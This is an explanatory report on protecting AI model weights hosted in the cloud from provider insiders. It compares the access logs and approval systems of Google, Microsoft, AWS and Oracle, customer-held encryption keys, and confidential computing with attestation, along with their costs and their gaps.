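Google Cloud's *Understanding and using Access Transparency logs* gives a sample entry in which a Google engineer reads one object in Cloud Storage, Google's file store, to deal with a customer's support case. The entry contains:

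- the time, the product and the name of the object;
- the case number and a code for the reason;
- the engineer's employer and job family, the country of his permanent desk (the United States) and the country he was working from (Canada);
- the type of action and the highest level of permission he had;
- the customer's approval, if it uses Access Approval.

The entry has no field for the engineer's name or the amount of data read. "DATA_READ" in its permission field means that the engineer had permission to read customer data, but Google warns that it does not confirm that the engineer did so.

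The reason codes follow Google's four published grounds for access, with separate codes for production alerts and other troubleshooting. The job title "Support Agent" means the actor is an AI agent, for which Google gives no country. The log can include lookups of customer content in the debugging console of AI Platform, the predecessor of Vertex AI, so it is relevant to hosted models as well as stored files.

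Coverage varies by product. For example, Google Cloud's *Supported services* noted in 2025 that support staff could view the text of a customer's BigQuery database queries without necessarily creating a log entry, although viewing the query results did create one.

With Access Approval, Google's staff need the customer's consent before they access data in the services the customer has enrolled. Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Approval* explains that the customer receives each request by email or automated message, can approve or deny it, and can withdraw an approval while it is active. The request states a reason, an expiry time and the countries from which the employee may work.

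An approver should check which resource a request names, because approval covers everything inside it, according to Google Cloud's *Anatomy of an Access Approval request*. Approving a request for a bucket therefore opens every file in it, and approving one for a project gives even broader access. Google's sample request is for access to a whole project for five days.

Customers can limit approvals to certain reasons, such as support cases they opened. They can also have approvals signed with their own key, which may be stored outside Google. Combined with Key Access Justifications, which attaches a reason to each use of an encryption key, signed approvals can block administrative requests that lack the customer's signature.

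Access Approval can reduce reliability. Google Cloud warns that support may become much slower and that its service guarantees do not cover disruption to the extent that Access Approval contributed to it. It advises customers not to enable Access Approval for projects that may need high availability, which a company needs if it sells access to a model around the clock. The company could put the weights in a separate project with Access Approval switched on, but a fault in that project would still stop new inference servers from starting.

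### Oracle's keystroke log and AWS's signed permits

Oracle shows customers the most detail of the four, though only for some products. Oracle's *Operator Access Control* (2026) covers its Exadata database machines and Compute Cloud@Customer, a version of its cloud that runs in the customer's own building. It does not cover ordinary rented GPU servers.

By default, the machines under this control have no accounts that Oracle's staff can use to log in. An engineer who needs access requests one of several privilege levels, ranging from basic diagnostics to full control of everything except the customer's own virtual machines. After the customer approves, the system creates a temporary account for that engineer and blocks commands outside the approved level. The engineer's commands and keystrokes typically reach the customer's log within 30 seconds. If the customer revokes the approval, the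 system ends the session, stops any programs the engineer started and deletes the account.

Customers can approve some levels of access in advance, for example during planned maintenance. Oracle asks those who prefer to decide each time to answer within 15 minutes, and may exclude an outage from its availability calculations if a late answer contributed to it. Oracle also warns that an engineer with the highest level of access can stop the machine from exporting its audit logs. For machines in customers' buildings, Oracle keeps separate records on the gateway servers through which its staff connect. For other Oracle cloud resources, *Managed Access Overview* describes a similar approval process with temporary credentials and logs of the operator's actions.

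AWS support staff usually work in a role that gives no access to customer data. For cases they cannot solve in that role, AWS's *Welcome* (2026) describes a control called AWS Support authorization, which uses signed permits.

A permit states which actions support staff may take, on which resources and during what period. The customer can create permits in advance or when staff request access. Either way, the customer signs the authorisation with their own key, although that key stays inside AWS's key management service. AWS says that without a permit, its support staff cannot see the information they asked for.

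AWS logs the request, the use of the customer's key and each action that support staff take. If an engineer reads diagnostic data from a database five times, the customer sees five entries. Customers can use software to approve low-risk requests automatically. AWS's examples mostly involve databases, so a developer should check whether the services that hold and run its model are covered. The information may leave the region where the customer stores its data.

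### What the customer never hears about

Microsoft and Google publish the cases in which customers do not get the usual access request or log entry. Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions* also apply to Access Approval, which has further exceptions.

| Kind of access | Azure Customer Lockbox | Google Access Transparency log | Google Access Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | No request | Entry, with a reason code | Google may approve the request itself and mark it "auto-approved" |
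| Accidental exposure | No request | Not a separate exclusion; no entry if the access did not target customer data | Same as the log |
| Legal demands | No request | Entry, unless the law forbids telling the customer | "Auto-approved", unless the law forbids telling the customer |
| Access the customer granted itself | Not a listed exclusion | No entry; the customer's ordinary audit log records it if switched on | No request |
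| Access that does not target customer data | No request, since Lockbox concerns direct access to customer data | No entry | No request |
| Automated systems running reviewed code | Outside its scope, since Lockbox concerns requests by engineers | No entry | No request |

The last row matters most for weights, because a harmful code change that got past the reviewers would count as normal operation in Google's log. Oracle's control also covers only staff who log in, not its automated tools.

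Emergencies are the broadest exception for access by people. Microsoft once limited its exception to restoring services and preventing the loss or corruption of data. The current wording also covers urgent investigations of "a security or abuse incident". Microsoft says emergency access is rare and usually doesn't require customer data.

Google has narrowed its exception somewhat. Emergency and legal access used to bypass Access Approval entirely, but customers can now at least see it in the list of past requests. Google also turns off automatic approval for customers who use its EU Data Boundary with Access Justifications or its Sovereign Controls by Partners.

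Oracle has no emergency way to log in remotely. If its approval system fails on a machine in the customer's building, Oracle's engineers travel there and the customer's staff escort them to the machine. In Oracle's own data centres, the company's usual physical security rules apply instead.

### An outage at 3 a.m.

Suppose that at 3 a.m. on a Saturday a storage fault stops a developer's inference servers from loading the weights. The provider's engineers believe they need to look inside the developer's bucket to fix the fault.

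On Azure, the outcome depends on how Microsoft classifies the fault. If it is part of a major outage, Microsoft may treat the repair as an emergency, in which case the developer would find no lockbox request when it checked on Monday. If the fault affected only the developer's own servers and it opened a ticket, its approvers would get an email. The engineers could not open the bucket until one of them approved the request, which would lapse at about 3 a.m. on Wednesday if nobody answered.

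On Google Cloud, a developer that uses Access Approval would probably find a request that Google had approved automatically. The log would show that the access was in response to a production alert, and would list the names of the objects, the engineer's job family and the country the engineer worked from. The developer could ask Google about the access but could not have refused it. If automatic approval were off, the engineers would have to wait for the developer's approval, and Google's service guarantee would not cover any extra downtime the wait caused.

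On AWS, the developer might receive a permit request if it had opened a support case and the storage service was covered. Its on-call engineer could sign a permit for that bucket, valid until 5 a.m., and watch each action appear in the log. But the permits and log entries cover AWS Support's actions, so if the storage team repaired the fault with its own internal tools, the developer might not see anything in the log.

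On Oracle's cloud, Operator Access Control would not cover the developer's GPU servers and storage. If the fault was in an Exadata database that the service depended on, the developer would see which level of access the engineer wanted and have about 15 minutes to answer without risking its availability guarantee. It could then read the engineer's commands as he typed them.

A developer that had not set up these controls beforehand would see less in each case, and on Azure and Google Cloud it would receive no access request to refuse.

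### How much is an approval worth?

A lockbox helps most when a request has an obvious flaw. A developer knows whether it opened a support ticket, so an insider who invents one will have trouble getting approval. An insider working on a genuine ticket has a much better chance, because the approver can check that the ticket exists but usually cannot tell whether the repair requires reading the weights file or only its settings. Refusing might also prolong a costly outage, which gives even a suspicious approver a reason to agree.

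A customer's approver who sees many routine requests may stop questioning them, as the provider's own reviewers may. Miller recommends sending each request only to someone responsible for the subscription concerned, to reduce "alert fatigue". How serious this problem is depends on how often requests arrive. Microsoft calls the need for access to customer data "rare", but its Lockbox documentation gives no figure. For most customers, infrequent requests might be a bigger problem than frequent ones, because the person who receives one may never have seen one before.

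Time limits on access help with forgotten permissions but do little against theft. The five days in Google's sample request is enough time to copy a one-terabyte model about 540 times over a 10-gigabit connection. A log that arrives quickly helps more, provided a person or an automated system is monitoring it. If Oracle's 30-second delay applied to a server that held weights, an alarm could end the session before the copy was 5% complete. A customer who reads its logs once a week might not discover the theft for days.

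The provider also produces the evidence that the customer is supposed to check. Microsoft suggests that customers verify that it follows the approval process by comparing its notification emails with the request history, but both come from Microsoft. It also points to an outside auditor's report. AWS's signed permits and Google's support for signing keys held outside Google improve on this because they provide evidence that the customer's key approved a particular request, though they don't prove that staff had no other way to reach the data.

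These logs still seriously deter insiders who use the official tools, because they record access that would be hard to explain to a customer who knows what work it asked for. An insider who can avoid those tools would not trigger a request. Customers can try to test whether the logs are complete, but only against access they know about.

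## Can customers shut the provider out by holding their own encryption keys?

A lockbox lets a customer refuse a request, but the provider's own systems have to enforce the refusal. If the file is encrypted, a provider without the key can't read it, whatever its staff decide. But the provider's machines need model weights in readable form whenever the model runs.

### Envelope encryption

Under envelope encryption, the usual method in cloud storage, a data key (typically a random 256-bit number) encrypts the weights, and a second key, the master key, encrypts the data key. If E(*K*, *X*) means *X* encrypted with the key *K*, the storage system keeps

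E(data key, weights) and E(master key, data key)

side by side. Before it can read the weights, the system that holds the master key has to decrypt, or "unwrap", the data key.

This arrangement is practical because the key system handles just the 32-byte data key, not the one-terabyte file. But the master key protects only the data key. Once the storage system has the readable data key, it can decrypt the weights without contacting the key system again.

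### Four places to keep the master key

The first two options, provider-managed and customer-managed keys, both keep the master key in the provider's key management service. They differ in who sets the rules for its use. Customers can also generate their own key and import it, which Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service encryption* lists as an option for companies that must bring their own keys. Importing a key makes little difference to who could decrypt the weights, because the provider's system still has a working copy.

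The third option is a dedicated hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them internally. AWS's standard key service already runs on such devices, so a dedicated one mainly adds separation from other customers and more control over its administration. Microsoft's *External key management for Azure Managed HSM is now in public preview* describes a module that Microsoft cannot recover without a "security domain" the customer owns. Several of the customer's employees each hold part of the secret that protects this domain, so nobody can restore the module alone. Microsoft says its operators cannot read the keys even with physical access to the host. But Azure's storage service can still use the module to unwrap data keys if the customer has authorised it.

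An external key manager, the fourth option, keeps the master key outside the provider's cloud altogether.

| Arrangement | Where the master key is | Who sets the rules | Who could get the weights decrypted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider-managed key | Provider's key service | Provider | The provider's services, and staff who can misuse them or the key service |
| Customer-managed key | Provider's key service | Customer | Services the customer authorised, and staff who can misuse them or get around the key service's controls |
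| Dedicated hardware module | A device reserved for the customer, usually in the provider's data centre | Customer | Services the customer authorised, and staff who can misuse them |
| External key manager | A system run by the customer or its partner | Customer, outside the provider's control | The same services and staff, but only while the external system answers |

The last column changes less than the others, because in every arrangement a storage service the customer has authorised can get the data key.

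### How the external systems work

According to AWS's *External key stores*, AWS's key service never contacts the customer's key manager directly. It sends each request to a proxy, a program that the customer supplies and runs. The proxy checks that the request came from AWS, can apply the customer's own rules about who may use the key, and passes the request on. The customer also gets its own log of these requests without relying on AWS for it, which is an advantage over the lockbox logs.

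Google's version, Cloud External Key Manager, sends requests to a system from one of several approved partners. Google Cloud says it never receives or stores the external key. The service supports products including Cloud Storage, virtual machine disks and Vertex AI, so it covers the usual places a developer would keep weights.

Both companies wrap the data key twice, first with a key of their own and then with the customer's:

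E(external key, E(provider's key, data key)).

Neither AWS nor the customer can unwrap the data key alone, because each controls only one of its two layers of encryption. An intruder who stole the customer's external key still couldn't remove AWS's layer. The customer can't remove it either, so a developer leaving AWS has to decrypt its weights there first.

Microsoft's newer equivalent, external key management, connects a Managed HSM to hardware that the customer or a partner runs. It was still a gated preview in 2026, and customers needed their Microsoft account team to enable it. Securosys (2026), a Swiss security company, announced a compatible proxy on 8 July.

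### Loading weights with an external key

Take a developer that keeps its weights in S3 under an external key and starts a new inference server.

1. The server asks S3 for the weights file.
2. S3 sends the wrapped data key to AWS's key service.
3. The key service signs a request and forwards the wrapped key to the developer's proxy.
4. The proxy accepts the request, and the developer's key manager removes the outer layer of encryption.
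5. The key service removes the inner layer and gives S3 the readable data key.
6. S3 decrypts the file and sends it over an encrypted link to the server, which loads the weights into its memory and accelerators.

The developer can refuse at step 4. Once the key is released at step 5, an AWS service can decrypt the whole file. After step 6, the weights stay unencrypted in the server's memory for as long as the model runs. The external key manager no longer protects them, so an operator who found a way to read that memory would not need a key.

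If the developer encrypts the weights file before uploading it, S3 stores a file it cannot read, and the data key goes to the inference server instead of S3. AWS's external key stores support this, although AWS's key service still briefly handles the readable data key. The inference server could avoid that by fetching the key directly from the developer's own key system. The weights would still end up in memory on a provider's host, so some designs use confidential computing to verify what software a machine is running before releasing the key to it. Customers of ordinary managed model services have none of these options.

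### Making Google give a reason

Google's Key Access Justifications feature can attach a reason to every use of a key. The customer writes a policy listing the reasons it accepts, and the key system automatically refuses the rest. Google Cloud's *Justification reason codes* lists the customer's own requests as well as Google's usual grounds for staff access, such as support cases and legal demands. For some sovereign cloud packages, the external key manager enforces the policy, and Google says it cannot change a policy there.

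A developer could refuse every key request whose stated reason involves Google's staff. But Google Cloud's *Configure Key Access Justifications with Cloud KMS and Cloud HSM* describes access started by the customer and system operations started by Google as essential for normal functioning, so the developer could not refuse requests that give those reasons. Google's systems generate the reasons, and the external key manager has no independent way to check them. An employee who got harmful code into the storage service might therefore produce requests that look like ordinary system operations.

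When a technical fault prevents Google from giving a precise reason, it may use a general code, "customer-authorized workflow servicing", which can cover support work and access by Google to keep its systems reliable. Google recommends allowing this code to reduce the risk of an outage. A developer that refuses support access but follows this advice can still let support access through under the general code.

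Google also marks requests as "modified" if, within the past seven days, a Google administrator has reset the customer's main administrator account or an emergency operation has touched the same project. The mark is a useful warning because an insider could reset the account and then pose as the customer. But the developer's own requests are marked too, so a policy of refusing marked requests could stop its inference servers from loading weights for a week.

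The feature covers less than the external key manager does. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Key Access Justifications*, it is available only to customers of Assured Workloads, Google's set of compliance packages, and does not cover some virtual machine and disk features. It also applies only to "the transition from data-at-rest to data-in-use", the moment between steps 4 and 5 above.

### What revoking a key stops

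In 2020, Google Cloud wrote that customer-managed keys let customers revoke access to their data at any time. This is true of stored data but misleading for a model that is already running.

When a customer disables a master key, new requests to use it fail almost at once. Data keys that a service has already unwrapped keep working. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* gives the example of an encrypted disk attached to a virtual machine. The readable data key sits in the Nitro hardware while the disk is attached, and the machine goes on reading and writing as before. The next attempt to attach the disk fails. A disk may stay attached for months, and AWS says that it needs no further contact with the key service in that time. (Another page from AWS places the data key in the hypervisor's memory, which may describe older hosts.)

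Revoking a key has different effects on different managed services. AWS says Bedrock loses access to a model that a customer has imported once the customer withdraws permission to use its key. According to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service encryption of data at rest* (about 2024), fine-tuned models already deployed on Azure's OpenAI service keep answering requests until the customer deletes the deployments. Revoking the key there stops only new deployments, further fine-tuning, and downloads of training data and results. The key covers the customer's training data and fine-tuned models, so it gives OpenAI no control over the weights of its own models.

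To be sure of stopping a model, a developer has to shut down the servers as well as disable the key. Google Cloud has a setting that shuts down a virtual machine when someone revokes its key, but the setting is off by default.

Revoking the master key after a theft makes the stolen copy useless if the thief took only the encrypted file and the wrapped data key. If he also captured the readable data key, he can decrypt the file for as long as he keeps that key. Sending a 32-byte key out of the network would not trigger an alarm based on data volume, though sending the file might. Replacing the master key does not help either, because the old data key still opens the old file. The developer would have to encrypt the weights again under a new data key and delete every earlier copy.

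Customer-held keys work best for permanent deletion. If a developer destroys its external key, every copy encrypted under that key becomes unreadable, including forgotten backups, as long as no service still holds the data key.

### What it costs

An external key manager has to answer quickly. Google Cloud's *Reference architectures for Cloud External Key Manager* gives it 150 milliseconds before the request fails, and AWS's *Create CloudWatch alarms for external key stores* allows 250. The delay can be a serious burden for databases that request keys constantly, but it is small for weights, because copying a terabyte over a 100-gigabit connection takes 80 seconds anyway. Restarting many servers at once puts more strain on the key manager. If 100 servers each load a model split into 200 files, each with its own data key, they make 20,000 requests. AWS's *Monitor external key stores* recommends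 a system that can handle 1,800 requests per second, which would clear them in about 11 seconds. A smaller system could fall behind, and some servers might fail to start.

Outages are the larger drawback. AWS promises 99.999% availability for its standard key service, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year, but AWS's *Key stores* lists no such guarantee for external ones. If the developer's own system is available 99.9% of the time, it will be down for almost nine hours a year, and new servers cannot load weights during that time. Servers already running should mostly continue, for the same reason that revocation doesn't stop them. Google advises running at least two copies of the key system on at least three machines each. If the developer loses the key, neither Google nor AWS can recover the data.

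Support is also incomplete. AWS's external stores work with most of its services that accept customer-managed keys, but not in its two Chinese regions. Google's external keys are not available in its "global" location. As of its 2024 guidance, Microsoft required Azure OpenAI customers to keep their keys in Azure Key Vault. It offers customer-managed keys for its newer Foundry platform only in some regions.

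AWS and Microsoft both discourage most customers from using external keys. AWS calls all its key options equally secure and says the added risks of external keys will outweigh the "perceived security benefits" for most workloads. It suggests importing a key that expires after a short time instead. Both companies would rather customers used the provider's key services, but the technical argument is reasonable for a customer that trusts its provider. It is much weaker for a customer worried about the provider itself, because an imported key stays in the provider's system until it expires.

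### The key that Microsoft keeps

On some services, the provider can still decrypt data when the customer supplies the keys. Microsoft 365's Customer Key feature lets large customers encrypt their data with two master keys of their own. Microsoft's *Learn about the availability key for Customer Key* explains that Microsoft creates a third, the availability key, which can decrypt the data without the other two.

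The availability key exists for a sound reason. Without it, a dishonest or careless administrator at the customer could destroy both of the customer's keys, and the company would lose all its mail and documents. Microsoft says that none of its employees can see the availability key and that only its software can use it. Engineers who manage the system where the key is stored need a manager's approval.

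For files in SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft uses the availability key only when the customer asks for recovery. For Exchange mail, the software uses it automatically when it cannot reach the customer's keys. If the customer has deliberately blocked access, users can no longer open their mail, but Exchange can still use the key for internal work such as building search indexes and moving mailboxes. It can do so until the key is deleted, which the customer can order when it leaves the service. The customer's audit log records each use by Exchange.

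Customer Key protects office data, not model weights, so it is only an example of how a provider may keep a recovery key. An AI developer should ask any service that stores its weights whether such a key exists, who can use it, and whether it still works after the developer revokes its own keys.

### What customer-held keys do against each danger

The table assumes an external key manager, with the weights in an ordinary storage service and no confidential computing.

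| Source of danger | What the keys prevent | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Employee acting alone | Reading stolen disks, backups or stored files without going through an authorised service | Reading a running server's memory, or misusing the storage service |
| Employee whom someone bribes or threatens | The same, and the developer can cut off stored copies if it learns of the threat in time | The recruiter can choose someone who works on running machines |
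| Outsider using an employee's account | The same, and the developer's own log may show unusual requests | Requests that look like the developer's own normal activity |
| The provider's managers | Decrypting stored weights after the developer has withdrawn access | Changing the provider's software to keep a data key or a copy of the weights during a normal load |
| A government acting through the provider | Obtaining readable stored weights from the provider alone, once access is withdrawn | Copying from a running server, or a legal order to whoever holds the key |

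For a model that serves the public all day, these protections are fairly weak, because the weights are always in some server's memory and the developer cannot withdraw access without shutting the service down. They are much stronger for a model that nobody is running, such as a retired version or an unreleased copy saved during training. If the developer encrypts such a file before uploading it and keeps the key outside the cloud, the provider's staff can copy the file but cannot read it.

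## How does confidential computing protect weights from the people who run the servers?

Confidential computing is meant to protect the readable copy of the weights in a running server's memory. A key held outside the cloud protects only the stored copy. The processor shields a program's memory from everyone else on the machine, including the host's administrators. It also gives the developer signed evidence of which program is running, to check before releasing the key to the weights.

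### What a protected virtual machine hides

AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX are the two main designs for ordinary processors. Both protect a whole virtual machine, usually called a confidential virtual machine, so a developer can run mostly unchanged software inside it.

The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor and the host's operating system never hold. Data is readable inside the processor during calculations, and the processor encrypts it before sending it to the memory chips. An engineer who logs in to the host and copies this memory gets scrambled data at best, as does anyone who reads a crash dump of the whole host or the copy the hypervisor makes when it moves a running virtual machine elsewhere.

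Encryption alone would not be enough, because the hypervisor decides which physical memory each virtual machine uses. It could trick the software inside a virtual machine by restoring an old copy of some data or swapping one part of memory for another. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that the hardware detects this kind of tampering.

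The hypervisor can still stop a confidential virtual machine, slow it down, and monitor how much data it sends and when. The virtual machine also has to share some unprotected memory with the host to use disks and networks, so its software must encrypt anything secret before putting it there.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic list Google's and Microsoft's confidential virtual machines alongside AWS's Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated environments on Nitro hosts. On Google Cloud and Azure, the isolation comes from a processor that another company designed, while Nitro Enclaves rely largely on AWS's own hardware and hypervisor. Nitro Enclaves can therefore protect a developer from a dishonest AWS engineer, but they offer weaker protection against AWS as a company.

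### From measurement to key

Attestation lets a developer give the decryption key to a particular program instead of to whoever controls the server. The developer encrypts the weights, uploads them, and keeps the key in a key service. The developer also builds the program that will load the model and records its measurement, a short number called a hash that is calculated from the program's contents. Changing even one character of the program produces a completely different hash.

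In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the protected machine then obtains the key as follows:

1. **Measurement.** As the machine starts, the hardware calculates a hash *m* of the startup code, the operating system and the program.
2. **Signature.** The program creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private, and keeps the private one in protected memory. The hardware signs a document containing *m* and the public key.
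3. **Check.** The program sends this document to the key service, which verifies that the signature comes from genuine hardware and that *m* matches the measurement the developer approved.
4. **Release.** The key service sends back E(public key, data key), which is the data key encrypted so that only the private key can open it.
5. **Loading.** The program recovers the data key and decrypts the weights inside protected memory.

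If a platform engineer alters the program to save a copy of the weights after loading them, the altered program has a different *m*, so the key service refuses its request for the key. The engineer can still run the program, but it has no readable weights to save.

The temporary keys also protect against copied documents. The engineer could take a genuine signed document from a legitimate machine and send it to the key service, but the service would return the data key encrypted for that machine, so he could not decrypt it.

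Attestation identifies the program but does not show that it is safe. If the approved program has a flaw that leaks weights, the key service will still release the key to it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend letting every party inspect the source code. They also recommend a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical program and can confirm that no one added anything. When developers find a flaw, they must withdraw approval from the old version. Otherwise, an attacker could start that version and ask for the key.

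The protection also depends on where the key service runs. If the provider runs it, the provider or an intruder with the developer's administrator account could get around the attestation check. Running it on the developer's own machines avoids this, but the developer has to write the code that checks attestation documents, and a mistake in that code could let a malicious program through. A third option is to run the key service inside the protected environment, so the key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this, though it is hard to build because some protected environments have no permanent storage. For an especially dangerous model, they suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

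### Two aims and two designs

Their paper distinguishes "confidential data", which means hiding users' prompts and the model's answers, from "confidential model", which means hiding the weights and architecture. A system can pursue either aim without the other.

For either aim, the provider has to guarantee that the hardware isolates the protected program and disables debugging tools that could look inside it. The hardware must also measure software correctly, and the key it uses to sign attestation documents must not be stolen. The provider may offer a way to restrict decryption to protected environments, for instance by having its key service check attestation. It may also guarantee limits on what its staff can do, including through the control plane, but outsiders find these limits difficult to verify, which is a good reason to rely mainly on the hardware.

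Large models run on accelerators, where their weights would be exposed if only the main processor were protected. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two designs that extend the protection to accelerators.

An accelerator can have its own confidential mode, in which it receives encrypted weights, decrypts them internally and turns off debugging and measuring tools. In one version, only the accelerator can get the key, so programs on the host pass along data they can't read. In another version, a confidential virtual machine decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the accelerator. NVIDIA's recent GPUs can work this way with Intel's TDX. The GPU releases the keys for the connection only after the chain of attestation passes, which includes a signed report on the virtual machine and another on the GPU.

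The second design is for systems whose accelerators lack a confidential mode or don't use it. The processor or hypervisor lets only the protected program reach the accelerator, or the developer treats the entire virtual machine, including the accelerator, as the protected environment. The weights travel from processor to accelerator unencrypted, and the paper calls this approach "not airtight". It works only if the accelerator also isolates its memory and blocks debugging.

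The paper leaves out the connections between accelerators, which matter for any model too big for one chip. NVIDIA's Blackwell generation encrypts them. Accounts differ on whether the weights are encrypted in GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid say they are, whereas Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe data there as unencrypted but private to the accelerator. Under either description, host software cannot read the weights there, but the difference matters more for someone who can tamper with the hardware.

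### How much slower is a protected model?

Asad and Grunseid tested one server with two Intel Xeon processors and eight NVIDIA B200 (Blackwell) GPUs. They ran each workload with and without protection on the same machine and disks. Both work at Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, so they have an interest in reporting low overhead, but they also published unfavorable results.

| Workload | GPUs | Conditions | Loss of speed with protection |
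|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, standard software | 1 | 16 to 64 requests at once | 34–39% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, modified software | 1 | 1 to 32 requests at once, short answers | Too small to measure |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | 4 | 32 requests at once, answers of 2,048 tokens | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 | The same | About 3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 | The same, but answers of 256 tokens | 14% |
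| Training models of about 41 and 43 billion parameters | 8 | Recommended settings | 10–13% |

The calculations on the GPU were about as fast as before. The delay came from communication. Each time the processor sent the GPU a piece of work, protection added about 12 microseconds, so the cost of one step is roughly

extra time = pieces of work sent × 12 microseconds.

In one test, a program answering eight users at once sent about 185 pieces of work to produce each user's next token. The formula predicts 2.2 extra milliseconds per step, and the measured step grew by 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79, so the program produced a third fewer tokens per second. Bundling many pieces of work into one command removes most of this delay. The standard software in the first row also made the GPU wait while the processor collected each new token, which a modified version fixed.

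The first two rows compare different models, so they do not measure exactly how much the modification helped. But in the paper's single-GPU test, the modification cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, the same as without protection.

With several GPUs, encrypting the traffic between them slows that traffic by roughly 10 to 18%. Software cannot remove this loss, but it can reduce the amount of traffic. Running MiniMax-M2.7 on four GPUs instead of eight halved the loss and still produced 94% as many tokens.

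Confidential computing makes loading the weights much slower, but loading happens only when a server starts. A one-terabyte model spread over eight GPUs would take about 36 seconds to load, compared with about 2.5 seconds without protection, assuming the slower of the two reported transfer speeds, 3.5 gigabytes per second for each GPU.

Academic tests on older hardware broadly agree. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) measured a loss of 4–8% on NVIDIA's H100, and the loss shrank as the GPU got more work at once. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on the H200, where transfers between processor and GPU were again the bottleneck.

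Speed is no longer a strong reason to run a model unprotected if it fits on one server. The case is less clear for the largest models. Eight B200s have about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory, too little for a model with several trillion parameters at one byte each. Such a model needs several servers, a setup Asad and Grunseid did not test. They note that protection blocks the usual direct transfers between a GPU and a network card, which would make this harder. Training is also more expensive to protect. An extra 10–13% on the $78 million that RAND cites for GPT-4 would be very roughly $8 million to $10 million.

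### Private AI systems already in use

Several technology companies use this approach to process personal data without letting their own staff read it.

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle requests too demanding for a phone. It runs on Apple chips in Apple's data centres. It keeps no user data after answering a request, gives staff no privileged access while it runs, and stops an attacker from routing a particular person's requests to a compromised server. Apple publishes the software so that outsiders can inspect it, and pays researchers who find flaws.

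In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud, on servers with NVIDIA GPUs, Intel TDX and Google's Titan chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes precautions that go beyond standard confidential computing. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of every piece of Google hardware the system uses. For any component that could leak user data, the software's attestation depends on at least two independent vendors, so compromising one would not be enough. Apple's ban on privileged access also covers the firmware and the host's operating system. Apple devices send data only to software that Apple has approved.

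Attestation can prove which software is running, but users still depend on the hardware working as its makers claim. NVIDIA therefore overstates the protection when it says of its technology that nobody, "not even the system's builders", can look at users' data. Apple also said that it would phase in all the protections over the summer, so the early preview lacked some of them.

Google's Private AI Compute, launched in November 2025, runs some AI features for Pixel phones on Google's servers. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), the main processors use AMD SEV-SNP. The TPUs, Google's accelerators, run on a "hardened" platform without a command line, which Google calls comparable to a protected environment. Staff have no administrative access to user data, even through emergency ("break-glass") access. By default, nothing leaves the system, including crash dumps,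 which could otherwise expose data in memory.

Outsiders had fewer ways to check Google's system than Apple's, at least at launch. Google's servers check one another against reference values that Google keeps internally. Google publishes hashes of the software, and NCC Group reviewed the design, but Google was still only planning to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

Meta launched Private Processing in 2025 so that WhatsApp users could have its AI work on their messages. Meta promises that nobody, including Meta and WhatsApp, can read those messages. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed the system and rated the lack of reproducible builds a serious problem, because outsiders could not confirm that the running software matched its source code. Meta has since made partial progress on fixing this.

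Customers can also rent confidential machines for their own models. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), which tested two small models on a protected H100, says that Google Cloud documents confidential virtual machines with H100 GPUs and Intel TDX. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) reports that Google has added a preview of confidential machines with a cheaper Blackwell GPU, the RTX PRO 6000. Google also released free tools that encrypt a prompt on the user's side and decrypt it only inside the protected machine. The security company DigiCert provides attestation that doesn't depend on Google's checks. Google Cloud describes its confidential computing as a way to isolate workloads from Google's own administrative privileges.

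### Hiding prompts is different from hiding weights

Apple, Google and Meta promise to protect users' data, but that is little evidence that they protect model weights. Google owns both the Gemini models and the servers of Private AI Compute, so it has no separate cloud owner to hide the weights from. It could keep a readable copy of the weights in ordinary storage without breaking its promise to users.

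Apple's use of Google Cloud is closer to an AI developer's situation, because its service runs on another company's machines. But in its announcement, Apple makes promises about user data and none about hiding the weights from Google, which helped build the models.

The two aims also require different checks. To protect prompts, the user's device must verify the server before sending anything, and to protect weights, the developer's key service must verify it before releasing the key. A developer could therefore hide its weights from the cloud owner while the cloud owner can still read every prompt, if prompt encryption ends at the provider's ordinary servers. It could also hide the prompts and leave the weights exposed.

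Developers of powerful models may find hiding weights an easier goal to adopt than hiding prompts. Hiding weights does not affect the human abuse reviews that some model makers require on services such as Bedrock, whereas hiding prompts from everyone rules them out.

### Who must still be trusted?

A developer can rent confidential virtual machines with NVIDIA GPUs, encrypt its weights before uploading them, and release the key only after attestation. It then no longer has to trust the host's administrators, the engineers who write the hypervisor, or the storage staff to keep the weights secret, but it still has to trust the people listed in the table.

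| Who | What they could do |
|---|---|
| Makers of the processor and GPU | Leave a flaw in the isolation, or lose the keys that sign attestation, so that someone can fake a protected machine |
| Suppliers and technicians who handle the hardware | Tamper with a chip or server before or after installation |
| Whoever writes and builds the software in the protected machine, including outside libraries | Add code that sends the weights out, or leave a flaw that lets someone else do so |
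| Whoever runs the key service and sets its rules | Release the key to a machine that should not have it |
| The developer's staff with access to other copies | Copy the weights from training servers or backups outside the protected machine |

The third row matters most in a managed model service. If the provider writes and builds the inference software, attestation only confirms that the provider's chosen program is running, and that program can read the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic address this by having the developer and the provider share ownership of the source code, or by making it public. Either party can then check that the program uses the weights only to run the model. Without that arrangement, the provider's engineers can still reach the weights by shipping code.

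Training outside a protected environment leaves readable copies of the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either training inside one or destroying the readable copies afterwards. Destroying them is cheaper but doesn't help if someone has already taken a copy.

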